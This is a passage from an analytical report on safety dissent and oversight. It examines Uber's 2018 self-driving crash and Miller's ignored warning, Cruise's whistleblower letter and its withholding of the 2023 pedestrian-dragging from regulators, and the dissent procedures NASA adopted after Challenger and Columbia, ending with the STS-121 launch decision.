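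Checking the camera recordings might also have worked. The 16 supervisors in Tempe would each have had about 16 operators to sample. But Vasquez did not work from 14 to 16 March, so a supervisor would have had to check older recordings or one of her two shifts that weekend. Nobody knows whether the older recordings would have shown her using her phone.

Repairing the software in five days was unrealistic. To keep Volvo's emergency braking switched on, ATG had to change the frequency of its own radars and work out with Volvo which system would take priority. It put the revised cars on the road in December.

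So the answer depends on whether Uber stopped first and investigated afterwards. According to The Drive's summary of the email, ATG had needed two weeks to investigate a near-collision in late 2017. At that pace, even a careful review of Miller's complaints would not have been finished by 18 March.

It is also easy to judge the recipients too harshly in hindsight. Miller had warned of a pattern and could not have known which car or operator would be involved in a death. Managers who have seen many harmless incidents tend to treat the next one as normal, as Vaughan found at NASA. Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) reports that when Miller reported a near-crash in November 2017, he was told that such incidents happen all the time.

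A safety reviewer would have had a better opportunity in the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, when ATG decided to remove the second operator. That decision raised a specific question about what would replace the protection that the second person provided. A reviewer outside the operations team could have asked, as a condition of the change, for regular video checks or an alarm that sounded when the operator looked away.

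### What a right to stop testing would have changed

Miller's email was only advice, so testing could continue even if nobody replied. It went to seven people, and each could assume that one of the others would deal with it. If Miller had had the right to stop testing, the cars would have stayed parked until somebody answered.

The American rule for offshore oil facilities covers only imminent danger, so it might not have applied to a month of minor collisions. A useful rule for test cars would also have to cover a worrying pattern and make a named person responsible for deciding when testing could resume. Miller left on 16 March, so if he had halted the tests on the 13th, somebody else would have had to defend the halt over the weekend against managers who wanted the cars back on the road.

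He might not have halted testing even if he had had the right to. Stopping 40 cars is a bigger step than writing an email, especially for someone about to leave. But he had asked for junior staff to be able to shut down testing, which suggests he thought they lacked that power and that it would be valuable.

No outside body was likely to step in. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with an operator on board. The state had an oversight committee, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the state collected no safety information from the companies. The governor suspended Uber's permission to test on 26 March, a week after Uber stopped testing voluntarily.

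### The safety department Uber built afterwards

ATG commissioned an outside review of its safety culture and conducted its own. It then created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. ATG moved the operational safety and operator training teams there from the operations department, making them independent of the people developing and testing the cars.

ATG also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee raise an issue and request a suspension of testing. This resembles Miller's proposal but is weaker, because somebody still had to grant the request, whereas Miller wanted junior staff to be able to stop the tests themselves. Still, a worried employee now had a recognised way to report a concern and, with a separate safety department, an obvious place to take it.

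ATG brought back the second operator in its test cars. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and its own software no longer waited a second before braking. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Supervision of test operators is also at issue in a 2026 lawsuit against Tesla, described in a later section.

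The safety management system was the slowest change. Manufacturers are now also expected to have one under the new UN regulation on driverless vehicles. In May 2019 ATG's system was at an early stage, and ATG expected full implementation to take four to five years. The NTSB considered the plan a good start and recommended that ATG finish it. In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) also urged Arizona to require every company that wanted to test to submit an application with a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before issuing a permit.

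ATG resumed road testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Four months later, it agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in the buyer. Uber gave up the programme well before the safety management system was due to be complete, and its reforms were never tested on a large fleet under pressure to launch. Uber now offers rides in other companies' robotaxis, including Waymo's.

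### Uber's response and the criminal case

When the email became public, Uber did not directly address Miller's allegations. It expressed "every confidence" in the team's work and promised to resume testing only after making safety improvements and getting Pennsylvania's permission. Uber also said that its internal safety review had covered the information in the email (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). That review took place after the crash, so Uber's response does not show what the seven recipients did in the five days before the crash.

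FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* notes that Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and prosecutors never charged any Uber executive. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

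## Cruise in San Francisco: doubts about launch and silence after a crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a human driver in September 2021. To charge for rides, it needed a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport. On 19 May 2022, two weeks before it voted on the permit, the CPUC received an anonymous letter in its whistleblower inbox from someone who claimed to work at Cruise. Unlike Robbie Miller, who had sent his warning to Uber's own executives, the letter's author wrote to a regulator that could refuse the launch.

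### The letter and the survey

The letter's author described "a very chaotic environment", according to Automotive News' *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whistleblower in letter* (2022). Cars regularly got stuck, alone or in clusters, and blocked traffic. Remote staff could sometimes move them, but in some cases the fallback systems also failed and the car stayed in the lane until somebody towed it. The author had seen a documented safety concern go unaddressed for six months when the process should have taken days. The author also wrote that Cruise hid information about crashes from employees who worked on critical safety systems, and that employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" but were afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expected.

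Cruise replied by citing an April 2022 survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94% of respondents agreed that "Safety is a top priority here".

The survey and the letter can both be accurate. The survey statement is about the company's priorities, and an engineer could agree with it while thinking that the cars needed another six months. If 2,000 people responded, about 120 did not agree, and it would matter a lot whether they were in marketing or on the braking teams. Employees who were afraid to admit doubts to their managers might also have been careful in a company survey. Asking the safety staff separately whether they would launch in June would have tested the author's claim much better.

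The letter is weak evidence of what most employees thought. *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (Stumpf, 2022) quotes the letter's author calling that part a "subjective opinion" drawn from experience and from talking to colleagues. People with doubts tend to talk to others who share them. The letter's claims about events are more useful because a regulator could check them. The CPUC could have asked Cruise for a list of every car its staff had to retrieve, and for the history of the neglected safety concern.

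Some public incidents support the letter's claim about stranded cars. In April 2022 a Cruise car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and on 28 June several cars clustered at an intersection until employees removed them. These incidents don't support the letter's claims about fear or the six-month delay.

### What the regulator did with the letter

The commission approved paid service on 2 June. A Reddit post on 30 June, apparently by the letter's author, complained that the agency had not replied. The Wall Street Journal reported on the letter in mid-July, though it could not verify that the author worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. A CPUC spokesperson then said that the agency was looking into the concerns. The agency did not say whether the commissioners had known about the letter when they voted, or whether it had confirmed the author's identity, which the author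 had offered to help it do.

Anonymity protected the author's job but also made the letter easier to set aside. The agency could reasonably hesitate to delay a company because of an unsigned claim, but the author had offered to identify themselves, and the agency had two weeks in which it could have checked whether they were real without delaying anything. A later section covers the legal protection available to car-company employees who report to a regulator.

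The Detroit Bureau noted that the CPUC could suspend or revoke the permit. Cruise kept the permit and applied in December to expand the service (Cruise, 2022). In August 2023, a week after the CPUC granted another approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues a separate permit for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

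### The crash of 2 October 2023

Most of the public evidence about the next crash comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for both Cruise and GM, examined what Cruise knew and what it told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, studied the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) released both reports that January.

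At 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing a road in downtown San Francisco against the pedestrian signal and paused in the lane next to a Cruise car. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

The car started moving again within a tenth of a second. The software had misjudged her position and registered a side collision instead of a frontal one, so the car tried to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. Because of a map error, it also failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped only because the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100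 feet. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that intense criticism of stranded cars blocking traffic could have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the lane by themselves, without waiting for a remote operator. This is conjecture, but it is plausible, because a company can fix a widely criticized problem in a way that makes a rarer one worse.

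### The next morning, hour by hour

More than 200 employees joined an online "war room" that night and the next day. They soon focused mostly on correcting early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew that night about the dragging, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood.

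At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted a message to a channel with 77 employees. He had looked at data from the remote assistance centre and seen that the car had stopped and then driven another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so," Wood replied.

More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00. An engineer who joined late messaged Wood to ask whether anyone had mentioned the second movement, and Wood answered that nobody had yet but he would. Gil West, the chief operating officer, passed the news to six senior leaders, including Kyle Vogt, the chief executive. Dan Luu, a software engineer, includes the messages in his notes on the report. In response to West, Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

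The full 45-second video, which showed the car dragging the pedestrian, reached the war room at 6:28. At 6:45 the senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public statement and decided not to. Communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

The engineering and safety teams met at 7:45 and 10:35 to work out what the car had done after its first stop. Quinn Emanuel's account of these meetings is only a few lines long and doesn't mention any discussion of grounding the fleet. Shortly after noon the teams presented a chart of the car's movements to the crisis group, and at 12:40 p.m. they showed it to the senior leaders.

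### Who asked about grounding the fleet

At the 12:40 meeting, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until engineers developed a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Vogt and West decided against it. They considered the data insufficient to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

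The teams' intervention was only advisory. Quinn Emanuel writes only that the teams "raised the question", which could mean anything from a firm recommendation to one item on a slide. The firm doesn't name who raised it or mention any written objection or appeal to the board or GM. The executives who ran the business made the decision about 15 hours after the crash.

Cruise had also prepared its answer for regulators before the teams presented their analysis. According to the talking points Luu reproduces, if federal officials asked that morning whether Cruise had stopped the fleet, a company lawyer would say that nothing had changed and that Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response.

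Vogt and West had a reasonable argument, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, and cars rarely throw people into the next lane. But the fault did not depend on the Nissan. In its recall notice a month later, Cruise wrote that after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, a car might pull over when it should stay still. Someone who had tripped in the road could be in that position. Because no Cruise car had injured a pedestrian before, the software's response to such a crash was also largely untested on real roads.

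Cruise might have found a middle course by making every car wait for a remote operator after any collision, though this would have blocked some lanes. Koopman recommends such a wait, and also argues that pausing the fleet would have given Cruise more credibility with regulators. Instead, Cruise kept its driverless cars on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks.

### How regulators missed what 100 employees knew

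Cruise staff briefed five sets of officials on 3 October and did not volunteer the dragging to any of them.

| Officials | What happened at the briefing | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The connection was poor. The mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging. | During the briefing, with interruptions |
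| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, 10:30 a.m. | The video kept freezing or going blank. | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video over a poor connection. The officials recalled one that ended at the first stop. | 13 October |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | A Cruise employee recalled offering to show the video. The CPUC official recalled no offer. | 19 October |
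| City transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | The video played properly. Officials noticed the movement and asked about it. | During the briefing |

The company planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. That would have been risky even with a good connection, because the video showed nine camera views at once and the dragging was visible in one of them. Some officials may also have looked away after seeing the Nissan hit the woman.

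Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging, but they were not always the people who spoke to officials, and attendance changed from briefing to briefing. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, and Prashanthi Raman, the vice president of global government affairs, both told Quinn Emanuel that they had gone into briefings without knowing about the dragging. At the 3:30 meeting, two of the four Cruise employees were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment when the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning". Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits these events well.

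Wood knew about the dragging and presented the video at all four briefings where it was shown. Before the NHTSA briefing, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer in case somebody asked. According to Luu, Fenrick wrote to Raman after the DMV briefing that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved" after running over the pedestrian. At that point at least two senior employees had reason to think that the regulators had missed the most important fact, and either could have called to tell them.

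Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and Fenrick and the communications director approved it. A week later, the paralegal filed the second report with the same account, without any lawyer reviewing it. Cruise added the dragging to the third report, in early November, after GM urged it to.

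Lawyers, government-affairs staff and one engineer handled these disclosures, while the safety team reported to the company's leaders. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, along with a regulatory lawyer, approve every future accident report. This would at least have required approval from someone who had spent the morning studying the car's movements.

### How far to trust the Quinn Emanuel report

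The report is strongest on who knew what and when, because much of that evidence comes from timestamped messages. Quinn Emanuel also included plenty of material that embarrassed its clients. Luu, who read the whole report, thinks Cruise looks both better and worse in it than in the press coverage. Luu also thinks Cruise behaved more openly than large technology companies usually do, though that is a low standard for a company that operates two-ton vehicles among pedestrians.

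The report is less convincing on whether anyone meant to deceive regulators. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish such an intention, noting that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and played it repeatedly for city officials. A company trying to hide the footage would have been unlikely to do that. This is a good argument against a company-wide plot, but a weaker defence of individuals who realised that an official had missed something and kept quiet.

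The firm also did not interview any regulators, even though they and Cruise disagreed about what happened in the briefings. Some contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or did not reply, in some cases after Cruise had laid them off. Two remote operators had reportedly described hearing bumps or seeing the car pull over, but the firm learned of them only after the layoffs and never managed to interview them. Koopman notes that these operators were contractors, so a statement about what "employees" knew can easily mislead a reader. He advises assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible for Cruise, which wanted its permits back.

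In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, criticises Quinn Emanuel for quoting Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealing nothing about GM's, although GM was also the firm's client and had pushed for the corrected report to NHTSA. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis. Smith argues that Cruise clearly misled the public and at some point began to do so intentionally, and that Quinn Emanuel supplied the evidence for this but softened its conclusion. The decision at 6:45 a.m. to leave a false impression uncorrected supports Smith's view.

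For anyone interested in safety reviewers, the investigations' largest gap is their scope. Quinn Emanuel did not assess the safety of the cars or the company's safety processes, which it said engineers should evaluate. Exponent also excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture. On the day of publication, Koopman complained in *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* that remarkably little of the material concerned safety. Neither investigation examined who had approved the rule that made cars pull over after some collisions, whether anyone had objected to it, or the 2022 letter's claim that safety concerns could go unaddressed for months.

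### Suspension, penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether the fleet could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made the risk harder to judge. The suspension was a veto, since Cruise could not resume until it had satisfied the department. Vogt called the DMV's director that morning to ask for another way to settle the matter, but did not get one.

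Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars to install a fix that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Vogt stepped down within weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that the company also dismissed nine executives and laid off nearly one employee in four. Eleven of the people who left had been involved, directly or indirectly, in briefing regulators. Since Quinn Emanuel did not name the safety staff who asked about grounding the fleet, outsiders can't tell what happened to them.

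The fines were small and hurt Cruise far less than the loss of its permits. Liedtke (2023) reported in *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise* that the CPUC had threatened a fine of $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000 and eventually agreed to pay $112,500. In September 2024 it accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. A criminal fine of $500,000 brought the total to about $2.1 million. In 2022, The Drive had put Cruise's losses at $5 million a day, and at that rate the company lost as much in about ten hours.

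The criminal case is also relevant to Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent. In November 2024, ten months after the firm's report, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets the agreed terms.

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and move the technology into driver-assistance systems for its own cars. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not blame the crash. Losing a year in San Francisco while Waymo expanded there probably hurt Cruise, but GM might have given up on the business anyway because it was so expensive.

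## NASA: from the Challenger launch to recorded dissent

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, a group of engineers spent about two hours on a call with NASA explaining why the shuttle should not fly in the cold. Robbie Miller never got such a hearing at Uber. A vice president of the engineers' company also recommended waiting. NASA launched the next morning, 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The official inquiry's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (Rogers Commission, 1986) reconstructs the call from participants' testimony, because nobody recorded it.

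### The evidence against a cold launch

NASA had postponed the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, rescheduling it for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). The shuttle's two boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint, one behind the other, stopped hot gas from escaping. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly.

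The joint flexed as the pressure rose, so the first ring had to move across its groove and close the gap within a fraction of a second. After that, the metal parts had shifted and the second ring might no longer work as a backup. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's O-ring specialists, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack, and sealing it with a warm ring to pushing in a sponge.

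Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked his colleagues in Utah for an engineering decision rather than a management one. The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked about 30 people at Thiokol, the launch site and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Some of the data supported a delay and some did not.

| Evidence | Result | What people argued about |
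|---|---|---|
| Flight in January 1985, O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far | Thick black soot got past the first ring in two joints | Thiokol's engineers blamed the cold |
| Flight in October 1985 at 75°F (24°C) | Some soot got past the first ring | If this happened on a warm day, cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that there was less soot and it was less black |
| Small-scale gas tests at about 30°F (−1°C) | No difference from warmer tests | The apparatus was not a real booster joint |
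| Ground firing of a motor at 36°F (2°C) | No soot got past | Technicians had repaired the putty in the joints first, and the O-rings were probably nearer 47°F (8°C) |

When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight, and nobody had calculated a temperature at which the joint would fail.

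### The half-hour caucus

Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old rules. He said that with such a rule, NASA might not be able to launch until April. The delay for this flight would probably have been about two days, since another Marshall manager expected morning temperatures in the fifties by Thursday. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

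Hardy's promise briefly gave Thiokol something close to a veto, because the launch could now go ahead only if Thiokol changed its recommendation. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, first backed the engineers and then asked for five minutes off the line to talk privately, but the break lasted half an hour.

Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and stopped when he realised he wasn't persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, which didn't persuade them either. According to Boisjoly, Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken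 in favour of launching.

The managers relied partly on tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. The managers concluded that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first didn't. But the engineers were worried about how quickly a cold ring could move, which these tests didn't measure.

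At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. He acknowledged the concern about cold but called the data inconclusive. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly later told the commission that he had already had his say and that managers were entitled to decide. The people at Marshall had not heard the private argument and could easily have taken the silence for agreement.

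### McDonald's refusal to sign

Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. As Thiokol's senior official at the launch site, McDonald assumed he would have to sign it, and he refused. He later told the Rogers Commission that press reports of his boss overruling him were wrong, saying, "I chose not to sign that." His refusal did not stop the launch, because Kilminster signed the paper in Utah and faxed it to Florida.

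McDonald kept arguing after the call, giving three reasons to cancel the launch: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and a storm that was driving away the ships meant to recover the boosters. He said he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why NASA had flown outside the conditions for which it had qualified the booster. The NASA managers replied that these weren't really his problems but that they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity.

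McDonald's refusal to sign was much clearer than his position during the call, but it came after his company had changed its answer. He testified that he never said during the call that he opposed the launch. He had remarked that the second O-ring was in the right position to seal, and a member of the commission told him that some witnesses took this as support for launching. McDonald replied that he had not meant it that way.

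### What the launch officials never heard

Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to discuss the recovery ships. They did not mention the O-rings, a question Mulloy considered resolved at his own level. Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich earlier that evening, but Reinartz decided not to.

The launch director, the head of NASA's spaceflight office and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. They also hadn't known that the O-rings were subject to a formal launch constraint, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Officials have an obvious reason to say after a disaster that they would have stopped the launch, but these three never got to make the decision with that information.

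### How the burden of proof changed sides

Before a normal flight, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. McDonald described justifying even very minor defects to critical audiences at Marshall. On 27 January, he felt that Thiokol had to prove the hardware wasn't ready. Lund gave way because Thiokol couldn't prove this, and he explained his change of mind the same way: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

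Even if everyone on the call agreed that the data were inconclusive, and nobody falsified or hid anything, the decision would depend on what Thiokol had to show. Inconclusive data would mean no launch if Thiokol had to show that the joint would work at 26°F, but a launch if it had to show that the joint would fail.

The second standard was also nearly impossible to meet. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the day of the accident. A proof that cold joints always fail would therefore have been wrong. At most, an engineer could honestly have shown that failure had become more likely, and Boisjoly had no data to say by how much.

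Past flights could not fill this gap. A shuttle with a 12% chance of failing on each flight would complete 24 flights in a row about one time in twenty. None of the shuttle's 24 earlier launches had O-rings as cold as Thiokol expected them to be on the 28th.

Mulloy's complaint still had some merit, because a new vehicle would hardly ever fly if an engineer could stop a launch over any condition slightly outside past experience. But this launch was forecast to be more than 20 degrees colder than any before it, and the hardware had no reliable backup. A short delay was a small sacrifice to stay within the known temperature range.

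### Deliberate pressure or ordinary procedure?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "at the urging of Marshall" and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. McDonald and Boisjoly both said they had felt pressure. Many later accounts go further and describe Marshall's managers as knowingly risking the crew's lives to protect a schedule.

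Diane Vaughan disputes this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that the normalization of deviance had led the managers to sincerely believe the joint was safe. Marshall routinely attacked engineering arguments, and by its usual standards this one had weaknesses, such as the soot on the warm October flight. Schedule pressure had shaped those standards over many years, so nobody had to decide that night to put the schedule before safety.

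Some of the testimony supports her. Hardy said that the discussion resembled many earlier ones, and his promise to respect a refusal suggests that he was not determined to launch regardless. Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, although he had reason to play down their influence.

The main question is whether Marshall treated a recommendation to wait the same way as a recommendation to fly. Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before. That could mean Marshall was applying unusual pressure, or that it was questioning Thiokol as hard as usual and Thiokol had rarely argued for waiting.

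Vaughan gives the better explanation of why the managers thought they were acting reasonably, and the testimony doesn't show that anyone expected the crew to die. But a customer can exert pressure without meaning to. Thiokol changed its recommendation after its main customer reacted angrily, without any new data on how O-rings behaved in the cold.

### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

McDonald stood up at a closed session of the Rogers Commission on 10 February and told the commissioners about the call. Thiokol then took away much of his job and shut Boisjoly out of its dealings with NASA on the joint's redesign. In May the commission's chairman, William Rogers, condemned the company's treatment of the two men. After members of Congress threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts, the company promoted McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

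Some of Boisjoly's colleagues at Thiokol shunned him, and he went on sick leave and then left the company. He sued Thiokol and lost. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his efforts to stop the launch, and he spent years lecturing engineers on ethics.

This was retaliation, and McDonald's fame and powerful allies got him out of it. An engineer who objects to an ordinary launch that then goes well would have neither.

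### Columbia and the price of safety advice

The commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes and reporting directly to NASA's Administrator. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986 but did not give it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to watch. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review of the shuttle again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

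On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme's budget affected how much oversight it received, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the managers they were overseeing.

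One official at the Johnson Space Center had four overlapping roles in shuttle safety. He advised the programme manager and also organised the review that was supposed to give headquarters an independent view, so he was assessing his own work. Most safety offices could not run their own analyses, so they had to either approve the programme's engineering or argue against people who had more information.

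During Columbia's flight, 17 years after Challenger, engineers who suspected damage asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers were left trying to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". The safety staff at the relevant meetings were largely silent.

NASA first told the board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not true in practice. Meetings discouraged people from speaking outside their own speciality, and managers sometimes disregarded safety time-outs, so the right to stop work did little for staff who expected their managers to ignore them.

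It's hard to tell how much of this silence was due to money, because the board had no comparison group of shuttle safety staff with independent funding. Other problems it found, such as understaffing and poor databases, could also explain why the safety staff missed the danger. The board did compare NASA with outside organisations. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch and is free of schedule and cost pressure, was associated with a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

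### A second chain of command

The board's main remedy was a separate technical authority. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the only body allowed to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The existing waivers suggest why the board wanted this. Of 4,222 shuttle components in the most critical categories, 3,233 had waivers, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

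NASA reorganised in 2005, and NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection for dissenters to the board's findings. The agency now has three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health, with their own line of command up to the Administrator. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which date from the system's early years, a disagreement between that line and the project's goes up one level in each, so a project manager cannot settle it simply by appealing to the project's own boss.

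The separation was less complete than the board had wanted. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, from the same period, let programme managers approve the appointment of some of the engineers who would check them. It also let one person act as a project's engineering authority and manage its systems engineering, as long as nobody assessed their own work. This has advantages, because someone close to the design knows where the problems are, but it restores some of the dependence that the board had criticised.

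Funding took even longer to settle, and in 2018, 15 years after Columbia, NASA was still working out how much independence to pay for. Managers decided that year to keep the existing model of independent funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). A plan from the same year set out to define the minimum core of technical authority that needed such funding and to look for gaps.

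### How a formal dissent works today

Anyone may file a formal dissent, but it must concern a decision that the dissenter judges to be against NASA's interests. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that NASA interprets those interests broadly, to include safety, mission success and the good of the individual project.

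Most disagreements never become formal. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a training presentation on an earlier version of the process, gives examples of remarks that don't count as formal dissent, including "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The dissenter also had to ask explicitly for a record and a ruling. These requirements keep the process from filling up with minor complaints, but they also mean that someone like Boisjoly, who argues hard and then falls silent, has not formally dissented.

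The technical authorities guide each dissent through the process, and both sides put their case in writing. If the dispute is between a project and a technical authority, managers from both chains of command hear it. Their decision and the reasons for it go into the project's records. The dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, whose decision is final within NASA.

In 2020, NASA renamed the "dissenting opinion" a "formal dissent", partly to distinguish it from everyday disagreement. The agency added the new name and an updated procedure to its governance handbook that August (NASA, 2020).

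The procedure would have helped in 1986 by taking a filed objection past Reinartz to Aldrich, and perhaps to the Administrator. But it guarantees only a timely review and a decision, and doesn't require NASA to delay the launch in the meantime. An engineer who objects twelve hours before a launch still needs to reach a senior official in time.

### STS-121: two recorded refusals

In June 2006 NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery on STS-121, the second flight after the loss of Columbia. Engineers had removed a large piece of foam from the fuel tank but were still worried about the ice-frost ramps, 34 foam coverings over brackets on the tank. NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic" on its risk matrix. According to Spaceflight Now, STS-121 would be the first shuttle flight with a system NASA had formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

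"Probable" referred to the remaining life of the shuttle programme, not to this one flight. If there was an even chance that the foam would destroy a shuttle at some point in the next 16 flights, the chance on any single flight would be about 4%. Someone could reasonably accept that risk once but refuse to keep taking it, although 4% is very high for a vehicle with people on board.

Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor voted to wait until engineers had redesigned the ramps. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch.

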